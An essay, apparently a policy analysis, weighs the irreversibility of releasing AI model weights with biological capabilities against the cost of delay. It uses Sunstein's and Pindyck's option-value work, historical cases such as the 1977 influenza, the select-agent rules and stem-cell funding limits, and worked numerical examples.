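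Human H1N1 influenza viruses vanished in 1957, when a different influenza virus displaced them. In 1977 one reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, almost identical to strains from around 1950. A virus spreading among people would have changed far more in that time, so many scientists suspect a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, although the origin remains disputed. The illness was mostly mild and mostly affected people too young to have been exposed to the earlier strains, but one widely cited estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000. Its descendants returned season after season until 2009, when a new pandemic virus displaced them. If the suspicion is right, one mistake put an influenza virus back into circulation for 32 years, and no public health programme ended it.

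COVID-19 has no foreseeable end. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. It ended the emergency on 5 May 2023, by which time countries had reported about 7 million deaths. The true toll is much higher. The WHO estimates 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Vaccines arrived within a year and saved millions of lives, but they did not stop transmission, so countries have had to recover while still living with the disease. People can pass on the virus before they feel ill, immunity to infection fades, and the virus has also spread among wild deer.

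An analyst can put these differences into the size of the loss:

Loss = deaths and damage in the first wave + (yearly burden × years in circulation) + cost of control

SARS circulated for less than a year, the 1977 influenza circulated for 32 years, and COVID-19 is still circulating, so its total is unknown. Someone deciding whether to release a model does not know which of these outbreaks a misuse would resemble, so they have to average over several to estimate how long it would last. The estimate also depends on preparedness, because faster detection and better vaccines make an outbreak more reversible. These measures lower the expected harm even from a model whose weights are already public.

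### Sunstein's two conceptions of irreversibility

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has tried to turn concern about irreversible harm into a principle for governments. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), he calls it the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle and admits that it is vague. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), he describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo, to keep one's flexibility while new information comes in. He finds a version of the idea in the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to discuss any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they go ahead with a project.

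Sunstein concedes that every loss is in some sense irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets that afternoon back, and an Alaskan oil project that starts five years late can never supply oil for those years. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how narrowly one describes it. "Hosting the model in March" is irreversible once March is over, while "hosting the model" is not. Either side in a dispute can call the other's choice irreversible by describing it narrowly enough.

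Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm are usually thinking of one of two more specific ideas. One is option value, a concept from economics that is also the basis for quasi-option value.

The other idea comes from environmental ethics and concerns incommensurable losses, where what is lost, such as a species of tiger, differs in kind from money or anything else offered in its place. Sunstein means that decision-makers should recognise what kind of thing they would be losing, not that such things are infinitely valuable, since people accept some risk even to their own children. He admits that this idea does not recommend any particular policy.

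Deaths in an epidemic are clearly incommensurable losses, but so is the death of a patient whose drug came too late. Sunstein himself warns that precautions can cause such losses too. Incommensurability is a good reason not to hide deaths inside a single total, but it cannot settle whether to publish a model. It is also not part of quasi-option value, because it would apply even if nobody expected to learn anything.

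Permanence alone does not justify special precautions. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but hardly matters. The formula above already includes the 32 years of circulation after 1977, so an analyst should not add a separate premium for them.

Sunstein's most important warning is that every option may cause irreversible losses. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions has unrecoverable costs, which the OECD also weighs, and may lead countries to build nuclear power stations with lasting risks of their own. He still concludes that the losses from climate change justify the investment, but he could not have reached that conclusion from the principle alone. He had to judge how large and how likely the losses are on each side.

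A choice can also become harder to reverse over time. Sunstein discusses a ruling by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, on projects that had started without a proper environmental review. Breyer saw that officials are less willing to tear down something already built than to stop it at the start. Managed access could likewise become harder to withdraw as more people use the model. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5, it objected to recalling a commercial model that hundreds of millions of people could use. Withdrawing a model with a thousand testers would have taken the same technical step, but far fewer people would have had a reason to resist it.

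Sunstein also notes that flexibility is not always worth having. Ulysses ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he did not trust the choice he would make when he heard the Sirens. A laboratory that expects commercial pressure to publish may have a similar reason to restrict its own choices in advance. Sunstein adds that the burden of preserving flexibility may fall on those least able to bear it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists adaptation to underserved languages as a benefit of open weights, so speakers of those languages would bear part of the burden if the weights were withheld.

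### Waiting to regulate and waiting to release

The advice to preserve the status quo is ambiguous when a law and a technology are both in question. The status quo is the absence of a statute for a legislature and private model weights for a laboratory, so each side can claim to be the one keeping options open.

In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, Rinehart (2025) makes the economic case for waiting to regulate. He argues that a regulator holds something like a real option, because it can act now or reserve its authority until it knows more. He reasons that early rules in a new market are likely to address the wrong problems, so a regulator should consider the flexibility it gives up when it adopts one. He adds that waiting does not leave AI ungoverned, since he counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards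 and other documents that bear on it, in addition to consumer protection law and product recall powers. The essay is about AI bills in general, not biology.

Biology has a test case, described in *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy institute, published in 2024. In 2023, experts warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism easy, and some wanted to ban open-source language models. But in January 2024, RAND found that the models of the day did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. OpenAI found at most a mild uplift from GPT-4, and a commission set up by Congress also saw no significant increase in risk. ITIF concludes that a ban would have been a severe overreaction, and it prefers to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses.

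This argument is good but incomplete. People waited, learned something and changed their minds, as they should under the theory of quasi-option value. A ban would also have sacrificed substantial benefits. Casper and colleagues note that the later release of DeepSeek R1's weights let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the best available.

However, Meta had already published the weights of its Llama 2 model in 2023. If RAND had found a serious danger in models of that kind, Congress could have passed a ban in 2024, but the ban would not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded. While the government waited, it kept the option to restrict future models but lost the chance to stop the release of those that came out in the meantime. The loss turned out to be small because the models were weak.

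People who treat withholding as the flexible choice start from this asymmetry. A government that requires laboratories to hold their weights can repeal the requirement later, although laboratories cannot recover what they spent on compliance and repeal may be difficult. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues against waiting until the danger can be measured precisely. He recommends maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He is right that governments often have to act on rough estimates. But maximin does not account for probabilities or learning, so his argument is different from one based on quasi-option value. Maximin also gives no clear answer if the worst outcome of a restriction is a natural pandemic that better tools could have stopped. Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if its uncertain costs outweigh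 the uncertain harms it prevents.

The laboratory example shows when each side is right. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a year of managed access before the laboratory publishes. If the laboratory would have waited and tested anyway, the rule brings only costs. If it would have published at once, perhaps under pressure from competitors, the rule raises the expected value from 25 to 38, a gain of 13. Let *q* be the probability that the laboratory would publish at once without a rule, *c* the cost of compliance, and *e* the probability that the government never lifts the rule. In that last case even a safe model stays private and the whole 38 is lost. The rule is worth adopting if:

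13*q* > *c* + 38*e*

If the laboratory is certain to publish and compliance costs 3, the government should adopt the rule as long as the chance of its becoming permanent is below 26 per cent. If there is an even chance that the laboratory would have waited anyway, the limit is about 9 per cent. If the laboratory would certainly have waited, the rule is not worth its cost. The gain of 13 also assumes that no equivalent model is already public. If one is, the rule would protect much less.

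Rinehart's argument therefore holds where developers restrain themselves or where existing law could stop a dangerous release in time. The events of June 2026 partly support him, since the government used existing powers to stop two models within hours, but those models were hosted. Khawam warns that once a developer has published weights, export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in its five biology cases and argues that no legal guardrails would have protected the public if it had not.

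Rinehart also suggests that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Past outbreaks give limited support to that. Detection was enough for SARS, which health workers contained even after it had reached many countries. The first international alarm about COVID-19 came within weeks of the earliest known cases, but that was too late to contain it. A policy of detecting harm and then responding is safe only if the harm is still reversible when someone detects it.

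### What has changed since 2024

ITIF drew a lasting lesson from findings about particular models. RAND's conclusion explicitly applied to the "current generation", which developers have since replaced several times.

Newer evidence supports ITIF's view less than it first seemed to. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Overall success rates did not differ significantly. But when Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the records for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), they found that lack of manual skill was only part of the explanation. In one task, 60 participants with AI help got as far as requesting materials. In their final attempts, 31 of them used the wrong components or the wrong method, problems a model should have been able to help with.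 Of the other 29, 12 succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers found, so a new trial could well show more uplift. The analysis was a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, the institute whose reassuring result ITIF had relied on.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled biological attack as a credible concern. European Union law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risks, although GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have considerable discretion over how to do it. However, many scientists still think that existing measures are enough, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, published in Japanese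 in September 2026.

ITIF's example no longer supports waiting in general, because a developer that publishes a 2026 model makes a much larger permanent commitment than one that published a 2023 model. This does not prove that a ban in 2023 would have been right.

The same progress has made delay harder. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 6 to 12 months. If one laboratory holds back its weights for a year, another developer may publish an equivalent model in that time. The first laboratory could still choose whether to release its own weights, but that choice would no longer determine whether the public has the capability.

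## Judging what is lost when capabilities and research are delayed

In the laboratory example, a year of managed access meant a loss of 10, and the full later benefit of 40 was still available. Real delays can do more lasting damage. Patients may die before a treatment arrives, and scientists who have left a field may not come back. If an outbreak strikes during the delay, doctors have to face it without the vaccine that earlier work would have produced. In other cases, the harm may end with the delay. A discovery that comes a year late may be just as useful from then on, and a company can sell its product next year instead.

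A simple formula covers these losses:

Cost of delay = (benefit per year × years of delay) + (later benefit × share never recovered)

The loss from a delay has two parts. The first is what people go without during the delay. It stops growing when the delay ends, but only part of it can be made up. The second is damage that continues after the restriction is lifted, such as the loss of a project that nobody resumes.

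If a tenth of the later benefit were permanently lost, the loss from the year of managed access would be 10 + 0.1 × 40, or 14. Waiting for perfect tests would then be worth 0.9 × 38, or 34.2, which is still more than the 25 from publishing now. The laboratory should publish now only if the delay would permanently destroy more than about 34 per cent of the later benefit.

The delay in the formula is the number of years later that the benefit reaches people, which may differ from the length of the restriction. It is shorter than the restriction if scientists find another route, and longer if they have to rebuild a team. Two American policies from 2001 and 2002 give some idea of how large these delays can be.

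### Anthrax and Ebola research

In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, and five people died. Congress responded with two laws that tightened the rules on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Laboratories that held them had to register, and the government had to vet everyone with access. Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University later compared scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the change. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover.

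*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* (Morse, 2015) reports that research funding and the yearly number of papers both rose sharply, but each million dollars produced far fewer papers than before.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

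The control also became more expensive, so the rules cannot explain the whole increase. Dividing by the control's rise leaves a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. Even these figures may be too high because, as Morse points out, the study did not account for the kind of research being done or the rising cost of laboratory animals and high-containment experiments. Morse helped design the first select-agent rules in 1996 and so is not neutral, but the objection is fair.

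The scientists were sure that the rules slowed them down. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, a news article about the study, some say that paperwork made projects take twice as long and that grant money was spent on guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, needed about a month to get clearance for the highest-security laboratory in 1998. By the time of the study, new staff waited six to nine months to start training in a lower-security one. The Army had added its own requirements, so the two laws did not cause all of that wait.

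Some of the losses people had feared did not occur. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010) reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and that no small group of institutions came to control the field. New scientists joined, though many did not stay, and international collaboration on anthrax declined. The study compared averages before and after 2002, so it cannot show whether efficiency later recovered.

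The most likely permanent loss is of microbial collections. Morse cites the microbiologists Casadevall and Relman, who suggest that many curators destroyed their collections when the rules came in because they did not want to register. Repealing the rules would not bring back strains that existed only in those collections. Officials tried to transfer unwanted collections elsewhere, and nobody knows how many would have disappeared anyway for lack of money.

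### Stem-cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private or state money for new ones. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect by counting the later papers that cited 16 early papers in the field, separating American from foreign authors. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a genetic technique that emerged at about the same time, to estimate how the American share would have developed without the policy.

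American follow-on research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was about 51 per cent in 2001 and 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003, then averaged 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007. If each year counts equally, the total shortfall over the seven years was nearly three years' worth of research. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable.

The 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, while other American institutions recovered only in part. Furman and colleagues think the leading universities recovered more because they found it easier to raise private money. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. American scientists also worked with foreign colleagues, and the policy had no visible effect on the papers they wrote together after 2001.

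The fall in 2001 is odd because a policy announced that August could hardly have affected many papers published that year. Furman and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about funding after the 2000 presidential election. If they are right, a government can delay research just by leaving scientists unsure for months whether it will restrict their work.

These results and those of a later study are both consistent with a delay of several years followed by recovery, although they seem to contradict each other. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on embryonic stem cells up to 2010 and found an early lag but no significant overall effect on American output. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of the papers, the same share as for RNA interference. Only 42 of the papers appeared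 in the field's first five years, so the total mostly reflects later work and is a poor measure of the policy's effect in the period when it hurt most.

Ten countries with tighter constraints, among them Germany, France and Japan, recovered less well. Their scientists produced 11 per cent of the papers on embryonic stem cells but 25 per cent of those on RNA interference. Such countries typically banned some of the research, whereas the American policy cut off one source of money and left others open. This suggests that the share of the loss that is never recovered depends on what alternatives remain. A biologist who can use a withheld model through managed access, or download a similar one, will lose much less than one who can do neither.

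Papers are only a rough guide to medical benefit, and neither study followed the research as far as patients.

### What AI adds to biology and medicine

Applying the formula to an AI model requires an estimate of the benefit per year. The best measurements so far come from laboratories. Kaelber writes that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, and that about half did by 2025. A single researcher could achieve little in a year at the old rate, but a small team can now make real progress cheaply.

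OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA in harmless bacteria, scientists tested them, and the model used the results to propose more. The final method produced 79 times as many correct copies from the same amount of DNA, and three repeat experiments confirmed the gain. Most of the gain came from a simple change in how the scientists prepared the cells. OpenAI cautions that the improvements are specific to its set-up. A 79-fold higher yield at one step also doesn't make research 79 times faster. If a project spends a tenth of its time on that step, even a perfect method would shorten the project by at most a tenth.

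Benefits to patients are still mostly projections. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that it had given the first patient a dose in what it describes as the first phase 3 trial of a drug created with generative AI. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October. The closest was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027, but people dispute how much credit AI deserves for it because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

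Most drugs that enter trials fail. According to FDA figures quoted in the tracker, about 70 per cent of drugs pass phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass phase 3. Together, these rates give a drug entering phase 1 a 6 or 7 per cent chance of passing all three. Drugs designed with AI may do better, but several have already failed. An analyst who counts every promising candidate as a future cure will overestimate the loss from delay by a factor of about 15.

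The defensive benefits are even harder to estimate. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina expects AI to help scientists analyse a new virus, develop a vaccine or treatment faster and then mass-produce it. These are forecasts, and she stresses that physical laboratory work will remain necessary for the foreseeable future, which limits how much both attackers and vaccine developers gain from AI.

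Safeguards cause a similar loss when they block legitimate scientists. Suppose 100,000 biologists use a model, ten people try to misuse it, and the safeguards wrongly block 2 per cent of the biologists. The safeguards would block 2,000 scientists to stop at most ten attackers. That could still be worthwhile, because one epidemic may do far more harm than interrupting 2,000 experiments.

How much is lost when a model refuses a scientist's request depends on what the scientist does next. The loss is almost nothing if a colleague gives them the answer that afternoon, but it may be large if they abandon a vaccine project. Anthropic, which keeps research-biology capabilities out of general use in its most capable model, could ask scientists who lack access what they did instead. Vetting scientists and then giving them wider access would reduce the number of refusals, but Hensley's experience suggests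 that vetting can itself cause a long delay.

### Deaths during a delay

A delay is hard to call reversible if people die because of it. Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, makes this point in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), published on the Effective Altruism Forum. He claims that delaying AI by a decade would mean nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented.

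That number is too high. At present rates, 600 to 700 million people die in ten years from all causes, so AI could not save a billion even if it ended death on the first day. But the argument holds with a much smaller number. If AI would prevent just 1 per cent of deaths, a year's delay would mean about 600,000 more deaths. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a critical summary of the opposing view, describes its supporters as treating postponed medical breakthroughs as negligible next to the risk of human extinction. But 600,000 deaths are not negligible next to a more ordinary pandemic, which might kill thousands or millions.

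In a comment on Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann objected that developing a drug takes many years, mostly for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Researchers basically knew of one biological mechanism behind Crohn's disease by about 2000, yet a drug that acts on it reached the market only a few years ago. How far this weakens Barnett's case depends on why development is slow. If every drug takes ten years to develop, a discovery made one year later still reaches patients one year later. If a shortage of trial sites or money slows development, new candidates have to wait in a queue anyway, and finding them a year later may make almost no difference to when patients get them.

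Barnett argues in part that civilisation would continue even if AI replaced humanity, because the AI systems would survive. Another commenter, Toby Tremlett, pointed out that biological weapons could kill everyone before AI systems were able to operate without human help, in which case the power stations would fail and the AI would stop too.

*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread of short posts, includes a February 2024 exchange about irreversibility. Barnett listed preserving option value among the possible reasons for delaying AI, but objected that the same reasoning would have favoured delaying the Industrial Revolution. A commenter, emre kaplan, replied that the changes AI brings will very probably be irreversible and that people are still learning about it. In kaplan's view, a 2 per cent better chance of an excellent future instead of a mediocre one matters far more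 than reaching the excellent one ten years sooner.

That comparison depends on how long the excellent future would last. If the mediocre future is no better than the present, a 2 per cent better chance of the excellent future justifies a ten-year delay only if that future lasts more than 500 years. For a one-year delay, the break-even point is 50 years. People who care mainly about those alive today could therefore accept a short delay and reject a long one.

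Barnett answered that all actions are in some sense irreversible, which Sunstein also concedes, and that kaplan's argument amounts to a general rule of delaying large changes. Another commenter, Michael_PJ, replied that delaying the Industrial Revolution might have been right if people at the time could have used what the delay taught them, but that they could not have. Michael_PJ's answer is better because quasi-option value depends on whether people can use what they learn by waiting, whatever the size of the change.

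### Defences that arrive late

Defences against epidemics are among the benefits that a delay postpones, and those against Ebola came late. *Ebola research funding* reports about $600 million in funding from 1997 to 2013. Nearly three-quarters went to preclinical work and about a fifth to phase 1 trials, with none recorded for phases 2 and 3.

An Ebola epidemic in West Africa killed more than 11,000 people, and yearly funding for clinical trials rose from about $7 million to $162 million. A vaccine that had protected monkeys in 2005 went into a large trial in Guinea in 2015, when the epidemic was already subsiding.

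A full test of whether the vaccine worked in people had to wait for an outbreak, but funders could have paid for phase 2 trials and a stock of doses beforehand. The main obstacle seems to have been a lack of money, so this is not evidence that regulation held the vaccine back. It does show that the harm from a late defence can be uneven over time. The lack of trials harmed hardly anyone for years, but may then have led to thousands of deaths in a single epidemic.

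An analyst can include this in the benefit per year:

Yearly value of a defence = yearly chance of an outbreak × loss from the outbreak × share of the loss the defence would prevent

Suppose a natural epidemic that would cause a loss of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any year, and vaccine developers could reduce that loss by 5 per cent if they used a model. Their access is worth 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.05, or 5 a year. In an earlier example, a year of managed access brought benefits of 3 and an expected loss of 5, so the laboratory did better to keep the model entirely private. If the 3 left out this defensive benefit, the total benefit is 8, and managed access becomes the better choice.

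### How much a narrow restriction delays

Barnett's figure is for a delay to all AI, whereas a biosecurity restriction could cover only a few abilities of a few models. Guy Raveh, also replying to Barnett's post, suggested speeding up beneficial tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down the large language models behind chatbots. Barnett answered that AlphaFold will do much less for human health than general-purpose agents that can do many human jobs, and that such agents are risky for the same reason they are useful.

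In the laboratory example, this disagreement depends on how much of the danger a narrow restriction removes. Suppose the laboratory can remove certain abilities that provide 5 per cent of the benefit, and that users cannot restore them. It publishes the rest now and adds those abilities in a year if perfect tests show that they are safe. If those abilities account for all of the danger, this plan is worth 0.95 × 50 + 0.95 × 2, or 49.4, compared with 38 for holding everything back. If they account for only half of the danger, the plan also has an expected harm of 12.5, which reduces its value to 36.9, and the laboratory should hold everything back. The narrow restriction is better as long as it removes more than about 54 per cent of the danger.

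It is uncertain whether a real restriction could do that. Kaelber doubts that slowing the most advanced general-purpose models or strengthening their safeguards would prevent biological threats as well as it would prevent cyberattacks. Restricting the wrong systems would sacrifice some of the benefit while most of the danger remained.

The stem-cell policy is an encouraging case because it appears to have reduced research only slightly. It was aimed at the creation of new cell lines, which accounted for less than a tenth of the papers in the field. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that American output of that kind fell by only about 6 per cent relative to the country's other embryonic stem-cell research. The select-agent rules are a less encouraging case. The government at first applied the same controls to every organism on the list, which Morse reports made legitimate work on the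 less dangerous ones difficult. In 2010 an executive order finally told officials to single out the most dangerous agents for their own security standards, and a federal panel chose 13.

Even a well-aimed restriction could greatly weaken defences, because vaccine design and misuse use some of the same abilities. Abilities that provide 5 per cent of a model's total benefit might provide 40 per cent of its value to vaccine developers. In the example above, the loss from weaker defences would be 2 a year. A laboratory could avoid most of that loss by giving vaccine developers access to the restricted abilities, provided that vetting takes weeks rather than nine months.

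## Judging whether a restriction can be repealed

The laboratory in the example always published after a year if the tests were reassuring. Governments, too, often adopt rules on the understanding that they can drop them later, but some rules become hard to repeal.

### Sunk costs and sunk benefits

Robert Pindyck, one of the two economists who developed real option value, describes two kinds of irreversibility that have opposite effects on when a government should adopt a policy it cannot fully undo (*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck, 1998). A policy against pollution may force power stations to install expensive filters, and nobody can get that money back if the pollution turns out to be fairly harmless. This sunk cost is a reason to wait. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may last for decades, and a later policy cannot prevent damage already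 done. Avoiding that damage is the sunk benefit of acting now.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis compares adopting the policy today with never adopting it, so it misses both effects. Ignoring the sunk cost makes a government adopt policies too readily, and ignoring the sunk benefit makes it too reluctant.

A rule that requires managed access to biological models has sunk costs, including the money developers spend on screening users and the research that scientists give up. Its sunk benefit is avoiding the harm from model weights that developers would otherwise have published before a later rule could stop them.

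### Pindyck's pollution example

*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) puts numbers on the two effects. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. A policy would end the emissions permanently, at a sunk cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, about 2 per cent of the accumulated pollutant disappears naturally each year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The damage that the policy would prevent is worth:

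300,000 × 20 / (0.04 × (0.04 + 0.02)) = $2.5 billion

Adopting the policy now therefore looks worth $0.5 billion.

The government could also wait ten years to learn whether the damage is $10 or $30 per ton each year, which are equally likely. At $30, the policy would prevent $3.75 billion in damage, so the government would adopt it. At $10, it would prevent only $1.25 billion, less than its cost, so the government would not adopt it.

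Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, because the government spends nothing for ten years and then has only a 50% chance of spending anything. It also allows $1.243 billion of expected damage. Of this, $0.824 billion comes from pollution emitted during the ten years, and $0.419 billion from later pollution that the government tolerates if the damage turns out to be low. Waiting is therefore better by $0.087 billion, even though adopting now passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

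Quasi-option value gives the same answer. If the government waited and learned nothing, it would adopt the policy after ten years, and discounting would reduce the gain from $0.5 billion to $0.335 billion. Learning adds $0.251 billion, because half the time the government avoids spending $2 billion to prevent $1.25 billion of damage. So waiting is worth about $0.587 billion.

The margin is small enough that modest changes reverse the result. If the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, adopting now is better by $0.162 billion. Pindyck attributes this to the greater irreversibility of the damage, but slower decay also raises the total damage that the policy would prevent, from $2.5 billion to $3 billion. If each ton did less damage per year, so that the total stayed at $2.5 billion, waiting would again be better, by $0.087 billion. In this model, slower decay therefore favors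 adopting now only because it increases the total damage.

The result also reverses if the government can repeal the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of its cost. Adopting now is then better by $0.098 billion. Repeal makes sense only if the damage turns out to be low and the money recovered exceeds the $1.25 billion of damage from renewed pollution. The right to repeal is worth nothing if less than 62.5 per cent of the cost is recoverable. It has some value above that, but it justifies adopting now only if more than about 75 per cent is recoverable.

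Pindyck notes that firms would put off some of their spending if they expected a possible repeal, which raises the share of it that can be recovered. For example, a laboratory might hire an outside company to screen its users instead of building its own system. But firms that put off protective measures provide less protection in the meantime.

Whether to wait also depends on the size of the policy. In another version, the government can choose how far to cut emissions, and each further ton costs more to eliminate than the last. Waiting is better by $0.068 billion if the first ton costs $4,000, but acting now is better by $0.076 billion if it costs $1,000. Similarly, a cheap, narrow rule on biological models may be worth adopting immediately when a broad, expensive one is not.

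### The good news principle

If the possible damage is $0 or $40 per ton instead of $10 or $30, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. This increase comes entirely from the lower figure. The government will want the policy if the damage turns out to be high, whether it adopted it early or late, but it will regret the expense of adopting early if the damage turns out to be low. At $0, it will have wasted the entire $2 billion.

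Pindyck calls this the "good news principle", because the value of waiting comes from the outcome that is good for society but lowers the policy's return. In biology, the good news would be that AI models add little to the danger. RAND's 2024 finding was news of this kind, and it would have made a ban adopted in 2023 look wasteful. People who want to postpone regulation therefore have to argue that such findings are reasonably likely and that, if they came, the rule would waste a lot of money or research.

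Under this principle, the worst case is irrelevant only if the average harm stays the same. If new evidence makes the worst epidemic look deadlier and changes nothing else, the average harm rises, and so does the value of acting now.

For a laboratory deciding whether to publish weights, bad news matters instead. At a 5 per cent chance of danger, the quasi-option value of 23 came entirely from the case in which the model was dangerous. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes a corresponding "bad news principle" for long-lived pollution. If the damage is lower than expected, a government can relax its limits, but if it is higher, the pollution is already there. In each case, learning is valuable because of the outcomes in which people would regret the irreversible choice.

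### From pollution to AI models

Most of the quantities in the example have a counterpart in decisions about AI and biology.

| Pindyck's example | AI and biology |
|---|---|
| Accumulated pollutant | Dangerous models that anyone can already download |
| 300,000 tons of emissions a year | New publications of weights |
| Natural decay of 2 per cent a year | The rate at which better defences make published models less dangerous |
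| Uncertain yearly damage per ton | Uncertain yearly harm from misuse of each model |
| Sunk cost of $2 billion | Compliance costs and lost research |
| Share of the cost recovered on repeal | Spending that stops, and research that resumes, when the rule ends |
| Ten-year wait | Time until better evidence arrives |

The comparison is weakest for emissions. Pindyck's models usually favour waiting, mainly because factories pollute steadily and a short wait adds only a little to the total. Adopting a policy, by contrast, commits society to a large sunk cost, as he explains in the 2006 paper. In his 1998 model, the government can adopt the policy at any time and never stops learning. With a discount rate of 4 per cent and damage that fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, the policy's expected benefits must be twice its costs to justify adopting it.

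Developers release model weights at an uneven rate, and the most dangerous model of a decade can be published in a single day. In the two-period example, a ten-year wait allows about 33 per cent of the damage that the policy could have prevented. If that share were more than about 38 per cent, adopting the policy now would be better. A single release during the wait could push the share past that point, even if the wait lasted only a year.

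The risk of catastrophe can also reverse the case for waiting, but only if acting early makes catastrophe less likely. Pindyck reviews climate studies that include catastrophic damage and finds that they favour earlier and stricter policies if the chance of catastrophe depends strongly on the amount of pollution. By the same reasoning, withholding one more AI model does little to prevent an epidemic if attackers can already download an equally capable one.

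### When a hold never ends

Pindyck's calculation assumes that the government repeals a policy whenever doing so pays financially. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims counts both sunk costs and political inflexibility as reasons a policy may be irreversible. A government that could recover the whole cost of a rule may still lack the votes to repeal it.

In the laboratory example, let *e* again be the probability that the hold is never lifted, whatever the tests find. With perfect tests, holding is worth:

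38 × (1 − *e*)

Publishing now is worth 25, so holding is the better choice only if *e* is below 13/38, or about 34 per cent. If the tests raise no false alarms but miss some dangerous models, this limit falls to about 25 per cent when they catch 80 per cent of those models and about 13 per cent when they catch 60 per cent. A laboratory with mediocre tests therefore needs to be much surer that it will lift the hold.

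Entrenchment also weakens the case for adopting a recoverable policy early. In Pindyck's example with 90 per cent recovery, adopting now was better than waiting by $0.098 billion, assuming the government would certainly repeal the policy after good news. If the chance of repeal is below about 47 per cent, waiting is better again.

People who want to postpone regulation face the same problem in reverse, because a government that promises to act on bad news may not do so. In the original example, waiting was worth $0.587 billion and adopting the policy now was worth $0.5 billion, so the government should adopt it now if there is more than about a 15 per cent chance that it will fail to act even after learning that the damage is high. Inaction can become entrenched just as a rule can, for example when companies have built their businesses on the absence of one.

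### Five restrictions and what happened to them

The probability of entrenchment is hard to estimate, but earlier restrictions on biology and AI give some idea of what it depends on.

The most successful temporary restriction was on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that banned some experiments and required special containment for many others. Researchers then tested the risk of the accidents people feared and found it much smaller than expected. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in the early 1980s, by which time most experiments were exempt. Congress had considered several bills to turn the guidelines into law but passed none of them,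 so the NIH could revise its own rules as the evidence came in. The guidelines still exist in a looser form.

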